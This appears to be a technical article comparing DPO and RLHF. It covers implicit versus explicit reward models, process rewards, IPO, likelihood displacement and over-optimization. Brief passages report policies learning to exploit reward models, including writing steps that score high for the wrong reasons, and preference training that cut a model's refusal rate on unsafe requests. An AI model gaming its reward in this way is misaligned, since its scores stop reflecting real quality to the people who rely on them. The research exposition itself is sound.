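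A gap of three points can matter when the reward model labels data for further training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on those pairs. A DPO-trained Gemma-2B won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, after correction for length. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised its win rate to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, but to only 11.1% with the implicit reward.

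The exceptions included a Gemma-2B model trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, which ranked responses in UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset, about one point more accurately with the implicit reward. Lin and colleagues chose the learning rate, β and the number of passes through the data to maximize accuracy on familiar data, so other settings might have given a different gap on unfamiliar data.

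### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the particular words in a response. In their simplest experiment, the prompts were questions about whether a model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models and tested them on paraphrases.

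The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate. This is far worse than guessing because they ranked the paraphrases in reverse nearly every time.

A smaller example shows how the difference can arise. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers (Yes, Certainly, No and Never), and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. The training data compare only Yes with No, and people choose Yes 80% of the time. Let β = 1, and suppose that training changes only the network's output layer.

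The DPO loss depends on log π(Yes) − log π(No), and the softmax's normalizer cancels from this difference. Training therefore raises the logit for Yes, lowers the logit for No by the same amount, and leaves the other two logits unchanged. The third column below shows the result.

| Answer | Reference | After training | Implicit reward | Another policy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.575 | 0.4 |
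| Certainly | 0.25 | 0.222 | −0.118 | 0.4 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.111 | −0.811 | 0.1 |
| Never | 0.25 | 0.222 | −0.118 | 0.1 |

The reward for Certainly has fallen and remains tied with the reward for Never, although Certainly means the same as the preferred answer. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. If that representation has a feature that is 1 for Yes and Certainly and −1 for No and Never, training on the first pair puts a positive weight on the feature. The model then ranks Certainly above Never without having trained on either.

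Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-token responses and fixed internal representations. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%. The explicit model can do better, but only if the representations separate good responses from bad the same way for new tokens as for old ones.

With longer responses, the order can reverse. Each training step changes the reward of a new response by a sum over pairs of positions, one from the training response and one from the new response. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Suppose both contexts give probability 0.5 to each of two interchangeable words. The coefficient is 0.5 if the responses use the same word and −0.5 if they use different ones. Training that raises the reward of a preferred response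 and lowers that of a rejected one can therefore have the opposite effect on their paraphrases. This calculation also assumes fixed internal representations, but the reversal appeared in experiments that trained the whole network.

### How two equally expressive models can disagree

DPO's derivation shows that, for every pattern of preferences a Bradley–Terry reward can express, some policy's implicit reward can express it too. The four-word example is consistent with this. The policy in the table's last column also predicts that people choose Yes over No 80% of the time, and its implicit reward ranks Certainly above Never.

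Both policies in the table minimize the loss, because the data contain no comparison that involves Certainly or Never. Which one training reaches depends on how a change that helps with one pair affects the score of another. In an implicit reward model, the change acts through the probabilities of particular tokens, and in an explicit one it acts through a representation of the whole response. The accuracy gap concerns which reward gradient descent finds from limited data, whereas the theorem only covers which rewards a policy could represent.

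With unlimited comparisons of every pair, two sufficiently flexible models would have to agree, but no text dataset comes near that.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some researchers had suggested that implicit rewards do worse because the same network must also generate text. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising the probability that the network generates it, and generating a correct solution can be much harder than recognizing one.

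Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank responses accurately even if the model rarely generates correct ones. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in 10¹² attempts, the trained model could rank answers perfectly and still succeed only about once in 45 million attempts.

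One experiment compared implicit and explicit reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. When both models were trained from Pythia-1B, the implicit one ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. The language model behind the implicit reward generated no correct cycles.

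Razin and colleagues tested two other differences between the models, and neither accounted for the gap. The first is that an implicit reward uses the network's representation at every token, whereas an explicit one uses only the representation of the complete response, so they trained explicit models on the representations at all tokens. The second is that the implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they trained implicit models without a reference.

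### Mathematics, code and public benchmarks

Reliance on wording has less effect when the test covers a different subject from the training data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics solutions, and averaged their accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
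| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the strongest evidence against implicit rewards. Their accuracy fell almost to chance when the subject was the same as in training but the solutions looked different. In the third row, implicit rewards did better by ten points, and Razin and colleagues say the cause needs more study.

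That advantage may not be general. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the reasoning section of RewardBench, where the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. When they trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit model scored 73.6% and the explicit one 62.0%. The studies' results also differ on familiar data, since Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than three points on UltraFeedback's held-out pairs.

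DPO models have often done better on public benchmarks than in controlled experiments. *RewardBench* (2024) reports that recent DPO models did well on all its sections except a group of older test sets. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether a model can detect subtle errors and ignore style, evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that DPO models outperformed comparable explicit ones. But these benchmarks test released models and don't control the training data, as Lin and colleagues point out. The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of the reward type itself.

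Scores also depend on the benchmark's difficulty. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original benchmark. A DPO model's rank on the original is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on harder comparisons.

Some developers don't document which reference model they used, although the implicit reward depends on it. *RewardBench* scored ten DPO models without their reference models, and accuracy clearly fell.

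### Scoring the steps of a solution

For a long mathematics solution, it helps to know which steps were good as well as whether the answer was right. A process reward model scores each step. Training one normally requires a label for every step, and these labels take a lot of work to produce. The Math-Shepherd method labels a step by generating several continuations from it and checking how many reach the correct answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra generations.

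Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost by training a log-ratio on whole solutions and reading off the score of each step. If r̂ is the implicit reward of the complete response, the running total of log-ratios after t tokens satisfies

Σ_{i≤t} β·log(π(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)) = β·log E_ref[exp(r̂(x, y)/β) | first t tokens].

The right-hand side is the soft value of the text so far, with r̂ as the reward. A step's score is the change in this value.

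Yuan and colleagues show that the total always lies between the average r̂ of the possible completions and the highest one. They argue that it may therefore be more accurate than methods that estimate either bound. But the identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the score of the whole solution. If r̂ is higher for incorrect solutions than for correct ones, the step scores will be wrong too.

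The evidence that implicit rewards are useful comes from experiments. Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 mathematics problems, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and checked the final answers. They trained the same model on these labels with β = 0.05, using several losses, including DPO and KTO. KTO learns from individual solutions labelled right or wrong, so it doesn't need pairs. To test the scores, they sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 problems and for each problem kept the one whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each of three models wrote the solutions.

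| How the solution was chosen | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution, no choice | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Log-probability under the untrained scorer | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 |
| Log-ratio, trained with KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Log-ratio, trained with DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |

The DPO version beat Math-Shepherd with all three models and needed far less computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second stage of training didn't help. Over nine settings, accuracy averaged 50.4% without them and 50.1% with them. Yuan and colleagues warn that the labels were noisy and that they may not have used them in the best way.

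The second row shows that, for solutions from the 70-billion-parameter model, the log-probability assigned by the scorer before any training came within 1.2 points of the DPO version. Much of the improvement there came from preferring solutions to which an ordinary language model already assigned high probability. The test also measures only whether the scores help select a correct final answer, so a scorer could do well on it without locating the step where a bad solution went wrong.

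The DPO version was much worse at solving problems than at scoring answers. Its problem-solving accuracy fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8%. Of the losses they tried, KTO produced the worst scorer but was the only one that improved problem-solving, raising accuracy to 46.6%. These results fit Razin and colleagues' finding that a network can rank answers it can't produce.

### Using step scores in training

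Step scores can also serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. This is more demanding than choosing among finished solutions, because the policy may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which keeps updating the log-ratio model on the policy's latest solutions. These updates need only a label for whether each final answer is correct. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved on the SFT model by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks.

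That figure measures the whole training procedure. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, PRIME adds the token scores to a reward for the final answer, and reinforcement learning on the final answer alone would probably have improved the model too. The same survey notes that when step scores are added up, small errors accumulate over a long solution, and the policy can learn to write steps that get high scores for the wrong reasons. Another method, PURE, instead determines the return from the lowest-scoring step, so that many good steps can't make up for a bad one.

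*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) scores each of an agent's actions with a log-ratio, using the previous version of the policy as the reference. Every such log-ratio defines a step reward that fits the Bradley–Terry formula. It is less certain that this reward is also a soft advantage for the task if the environment responds at random, because luck then affects the comparisons.

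Implicit scores also depend on exactly how a solution is divided into tokens. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares several process reward models and separates the steps with blank lines for most of them, but not for Yuan and colleagues' method, because inserting a separator would change the probabilities used to compute the rewards.

### Scoring individual words

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a DPO model assigns credit to the right tokens. They trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, using comparisons of whole summaries. In their main example, the writer of a post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the offer in the summary to $250,000 for a management position.

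The model gave low scores to the altered words, while the scores of the other words barely changed. It also marked the second error, even though the preceding text already contained the first. Rafailov and colleagues call this result qualitative, give a few more examples in an appendix, and ask for larger studies.

The scores might also be low simply because DPO made the model more confident. Suppose the SFT model gives the original word a probability of 0.9 and the altered word 0.1, and DPO squares these probabilities and renormalizes them. At β = 1, the original word then scores 0.09 and the altered word −2.10. An unlikely word would get a low score even if it were correct. Testing words that are unusual but correct would help distinguish the two explanations.

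In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use token scores to decide which tokens to train on. They first had GPT-4 assign rewards to the tokens of 1,000 examples. In one dataset, the top 35.6% of tokens in preferred responses received 80% of the total reward, so most tokens seemed to matter little.

The SePO method trains a small "oracle" model with DPO on part of the data and uses it to score every token by a log-ratio. A second, often larger model then trains only on the highest-scoring tokens of each preferred response and the lowest-scoring tokens of each rejected one. In experiments, SePO outperformed the competing methods while using 30% of the tokens, and an oracle could guide a model with up to 16.8 times as many parameters. These results suggest that the scores are informative, but they are indirect evidence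 that the scores identify the words people cared about. The second model's loss also differs from DPO's, since it has no reference model and averages over the selected tokens.

Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that an oracle trained on a random part of the data gives, on average, a pessimistic estimate of the reward. In the proof, they assume that the policies trained on random subsets average out to the policy trained on all the data. Choosing the subsets fairly doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the same two responses are compared three times, and the first wins twice. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, DPO on all three comparisons gives the first response a probability of 0.8. DPO on one comparison chosen at random pushes it towards 1 or 0, and the average is 0.67.

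### Searching for a better response

At the optimum, using the correct soft values to search for high-reward text is the same as searching for text with a high probability under the policy. Beam search is a simple way to do this. It tracks a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, extends each with likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results.

Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on the Pythia-2.8B summarizers, trained with three values of β. They had GPT-4 compare the summaries for 256 held-out posts with the summaries people had preferred in the dataset. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over one beam, which they describe as comparable to published gains from search with a separate value function.

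With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization, in which a wider search finds text whose implicit reward is too high. This is plausible, but the extra length still needs explaining, because adding a token can never raise a text's total log-probability. Many implementations of beam search divide this total by length, which removes the pressure towards short answers and may have contributed to the lengthening.

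The implicit reward also may not be what caused the improvement with five beams. Beam search can help an ordinary language model by making its output less random. Running the same search on the SFT model would show how much of the gain depends on DPO.

Letting a different model propose the text may limit over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues point to V-STaR, in which one model writes several solutions to a problem and a DPO-trained model ranks them. The ranking model can choose only among solutions that the first model was likely to write. They hypothesize that this protects against text that exploits the ranking model's errors, but they didn't test this.

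## If DPO and RLHF share an optimum, why do their results differ?

DPO and RLHF aim at the same soft-optimal policy, but the models they produce often differ in quality. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by universities, companies and open-source developers in which online methods outperformed offline ones. An online method keeps training on new responses from the current model, while an offline method such as DPO uses a fixed set of preference comparisons. The gap has several separate causes, some of which also affect RLHF.

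### Unanimous preferences

If everyone who compares two responses prefers the first, the Bradley–Terry model can match that preference probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward. The soft-optimal policy then never produces the second response, whatever the value of β. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more one-sided.

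Labels are often unanimous when each comparison has only a few. A single label is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer the first response, three independent labels all agree 52% of the time.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, because its best-fitting reward difference is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that explicit reward models underfit such data in practice, partly because developers regularize them. The fitted differences stay finite, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. But the protection depends on the size of the fitted difference relative to β. At β = 0.1, even a difference of 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

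To fix the problem, they start from a more general objective:

E[Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))] − β·D_KL(π‖π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from μ, the distribution that supplied the comparison responses. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. This Ψ has no upper limit, so raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.75% counts about as much as raising one from 50% to 80%.

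Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead. The reward of a response is then its average win rate, which can't exceed 1. The loss for one recorded comparison is

[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β)]².

A margin that is too large now raises the loss. The table gives the difference in implicit reward that minimizes each loss for a single pair.

| Share who prefer the first response | DPO | IPO |
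|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that for log-linear policies, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, minimizing the IPO loss is ordinary linear regression, so the optimal weights have a closed form.

IPO also changes the optimum. In the four-response example, with μ uniform, the average win rates of aa, ab, ba and bb are 0.692, 0.383, 0.542 and 0.383. At β = 1, the IPO policy produces aa 30% of the time, compared with 50% under RLHF's optimum. A response's win rate also depends on which other responses people compared it with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's exact solution to separate the effect of this sampling from the effect of the reference policy. This is useful when a model's own responses become the next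 round of training data.

### Where the remaining probability goes

DPO has a second problem even when preferences aren't unanimous. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The factor appears in both log-ratios and cancels, just as Z does in DPO's derivation.

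The earlier example shows how much harm this can do. The data compare only aa with ba, β = 1, and the reference policy is uniform. Two thirds of people choose aa. The last column is the RLHF objective, computed from the true rewards.

| Policy | aa | ba | ab | bb | DPO loss | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.520 |
| Soft-optimal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
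| aa and ba one tenth as likely | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.4625 | 0.4625 | 0.637 | −0.344 |

Moving from the first row to the last lowers the DPO loss but makes the model much worse. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward. It also lists an advantage of DPO over PPO: DPO's loss compares two responses directly, which avoids noisy reward estimates from single samples.

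In RLHF, the comparisons don't determine the rewards of ab and bb either, so the reward model has to supply them. Suppose it gives aa a reward of 0.347, ba −0.347, and ab and bb zero. The soft-optimal policy for these rewards produces aa 34% of the time and has a true penalized reward of 0.565, slightly higher than the reference policy's. A reward model that mistakenly gave ab and bb high rewards could lead RLHF to the policy in the last row.

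IPO doesn't solve this problem for ordinary text data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a single minimum, assuming that μ and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses. Jiang and colleagues object that a preference dataset contains only a small part of what the reference model could write. They propose adding a term that raises the likelihood of responses from the reference model's training data. This term helps keep probability on ordinary responses, but it penalizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from RLHF.

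### Why preferred responses can become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls. The loss allows this as long as the probability of the rejected responses falls faster. Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q* that some decline is to be expected, because

E_ref[β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β·D_KL(π_ref‖π).

The left-hand side is the average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference. It is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference. In the four-response example, the implicit rewards of π* average −0.173 under the uniform reference, so a negative average is compatible with perfect training.

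This identity covers all responses from the reference, including the ones people rejected. But developers often create the reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the reference matches their distribution, the average log-probability of the preferred responses must fall during DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. When they fine-tuned the model before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell, while the margin between them grew. Without that initial fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

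On a real dataset, DPO can still make preferred responses more likely if the reference underfits them, since fine-tuning only brings the reference closer to their distribution. When preferred responses do lose probability, the identity does not determine which responses gain it.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which responses gain the probability that the preferred response loses. They call this loss "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

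Their simplest experiments used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The outputs that became more likely included "Yes" with different capitalization or a space in front, which is harmless.

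A simple example shows how the opposite answer can gain probability. Suppose "Yes", "No" and "Never" have agreement values of 1, −1 and −2. The network computes a number h, and each answer's logit is its agreement value times h, with 3 added for "No". Training changes only h.

| h | Yes | No | Never | Log-odds of "No" against "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.006 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.721 | 0.013 | 4 |
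| 3 | 0.952 | 0.047 | <0.001 | 6 |

Raising h makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", so the loss for the pair keeps falling. But "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the easiest way to move from "Never" towards "No" is to move towards agreement, which raises the probability of "Yes" the most.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general version by treating the network's internal representations as freely adjustable. Answers gain probability when their output weights point in the same direction as the preferred answer's weights minus the rejected answer's. For longer responses, the similarity between the preferred and rejected responses' internal representations also matters. They measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which sums the representations along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm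 of the preferred response's sum. In the datasets they tested, pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

Displacement can undo safety training. In one experiment, preference learning meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing preference pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

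The identity shows that preferred responses can lose probability even at the correct optimum, and the geometry of the network helps predict which pairs cause large losses and which responses gain. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without initial fine-tuning and in models trained with IPO, so neither fine-tuning nor unanimous preferences can be the only cause. If "Yes" has a low true reward, a shift from "No" to "Yes" moves the model away from the soft-optimal policy.

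### When a model class leaves out the target

The explanations so far assume that the network can represent the optimal policy, though training may not find it. Results may also differ because the network can't represent that policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyzes how RLHF and DPO compare with unlimited data when the reward model can't represent the true reward, the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, or both.

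The four-response example shows the main results, with β = 1 and pairs drawn uniformly. The restricted reward model adds one score if the first token is a and another if the second is a. The restricted policy chooses its two tokens independently. The table gives the true penalized reward of each method's policy, and the highest possible value is 0.693.

| | Unrestricted policy | Restricted policy |
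|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted reward model | RLHF 0.693, DPO 0.693 | RLHF 0.682, DPO 0.678 |
| Restricted reward model | RLHF 0.678, DPO 0.693 | RLHF 0.678, DPO 0.678 |

When the reward model is accurate but the policy class is restricted, RLHF finds the best policy in the class because it maximizes the penalized reward directly. DPO finds the policy in that class whose implicit rewards best predict the comparisons, which is slightly worse. When the reward model is restricted but the policy class is not, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO still reaches the optimum because it doesn't need a reward model.

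The paper proves that these orderings hold in general, allowing for ties. If both classes are too limited, RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios; otherwise, either can perform better. An online version of DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy, can outperform both. But when only the policy is too limited, in some cases DPO can't match RLHF even with a carefully designed sampling method.

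In small experiments with GPT-2-large, the researchers weakened the policy by freezing half its layers and weakened the reward model by training only its last parts. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak.

They also use the theory to explain earlier results, with mixed success. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the 2023 film-review experiment to a weak reward model, but that can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

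With limited data, DPO and RLHF can give different results even if both model classes contain the correct solution. Suppose the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the soft values that DPO must learn may depend on all d features. For a two-token task with n comparisons, the paper proves that the error in DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n, while reward learning can achieve an error of order k·log(d)/n.

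The practical size of this advantage is uncertain. The paper cites a study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k·log(d) is about 345, so the bounds differ by a factor of about three, ignoring constants. The better rate also requires a search over which features to use. The computationally efficient alternative has a guarantee of order √(k·log(d)/n), which is weaker than d/n when n is at least about d², the range where the lower bound for DPO applies. The experiments do support the general claim, since explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, especially when data was scarce.

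### Why learning a reward first can help

Swamy and colleagues ask why online training should help when it adds no new information from humans. The reward model only summarizes the human comparisons, and it then labels the language model's new responses. They prove that if the reward and policy classes are equivalent and optimization is exact, the two-stage method and direct fitting have the same solutions, however few comparisons there are. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the optimum.

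They then ran an experiment under conditions close to those. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting model and data for the policy and the reward model. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, which rules out a difference between DPO and PPO as the cause. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the reward model's highest-ranked summary with its lowest-ranked one.

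The online version still had the higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o over three training runs. It even improved a model already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points across different amounts of preference data.

Several explanations don't fit these results well. Both versions used the same regularizer and number of training steps. Nearly tripling the number of online training examples by adding new prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier. Online training still helped when all the human-style comparisons came from a single model, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a varied dataset. Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on held-out pairs, but that difference also needs explaining.

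Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline DPO searches all policies. Rewards and policies can differ greatly in complexity even though they correspond one to one, because computing a policy from a reward is much harder than the reverse.

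This explanation predicts that online training won't help when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests supported this. For two-word summaries, online training gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the right order. A judge needs the human summary to compute this score, and anyone who has that summary can copy it.

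The ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. A reward model that hasn't seen the human summary for a new post may score responses badly, which would also make online training useless. The study's hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues, in which an implicit reward scored routes slightly more accurately than an explicit one, although the underlying model couldn't generate them. The summarization study reports only that it found less evidence against its hypothesis than against the others.

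### Over-optimization and repeated training

A well-known problem with learning a reward first is that optimizing it too strongly can make the results worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Optimizing too strongly against a smaller model lowered the gold score. The curve relating gold score to the amount of optimization had different shapes for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

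Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it consistently in three direct methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, across a range of KL budgets. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers lacked the resources to test larger ones. Since IPO bounds the margin for each pair, its over-optimization suggests that infinite margins aren't the only cause. A direct method can still move probability to responses that the comparisons don't cover.

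One response is to use a stronger penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the average squared ratio π/π_ref. Errors in the reward then affect the policy less than they do under the KL penalty, which makes the policy depend exponentially on the reward. The paper proves that its method, χPO, performs nearly as well as the best policy the reference covers, even if the reference doesn't cover every policy. However, χPO no longer targets the soft-optimal policy.

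Another response is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds and used a separate preference model to label the new responses. The version that corrected for bad labels, over-optimization and length together had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. All the online methods tested used new responses, so the comparison shows that the corrections helped but doesn't measure the value of training online.

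*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares offline methods with three rounds of iterative DPO. The policy is always Pythia-2.8B, and the explicit preference model has the same architecture. One of the offline methods, d-DPO, first trains a preference model and then fits the policy's implicit rewards to that model's outputs. This gives the policy a finite target even when all the human labels for a pair agree, which restores the protection that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to an underfitted reward model.

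### What the shared optimum guarantees

RLHF and DPO are guaranteed to reach the same unique policy if the assumptions of DPO's derivation hold, both methods use the same β and reference policy, the reward class contains the true reward, and both optimize exactly. Reward differences must also be finite. The comparisons must link every response to every other, directly or through a chain of pairs, and there must be enough of them to determine the true choice probabilities.

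If the comparisons leave out some responses, DPO and RLHF can have the same set of solutions but reach different ones, because the solution each reaches depends on how its network generalizes. If every comparison of a pair favors the same response, no finite solution exists, and the result depends on when training stops or how strongly the developer regularizes it.
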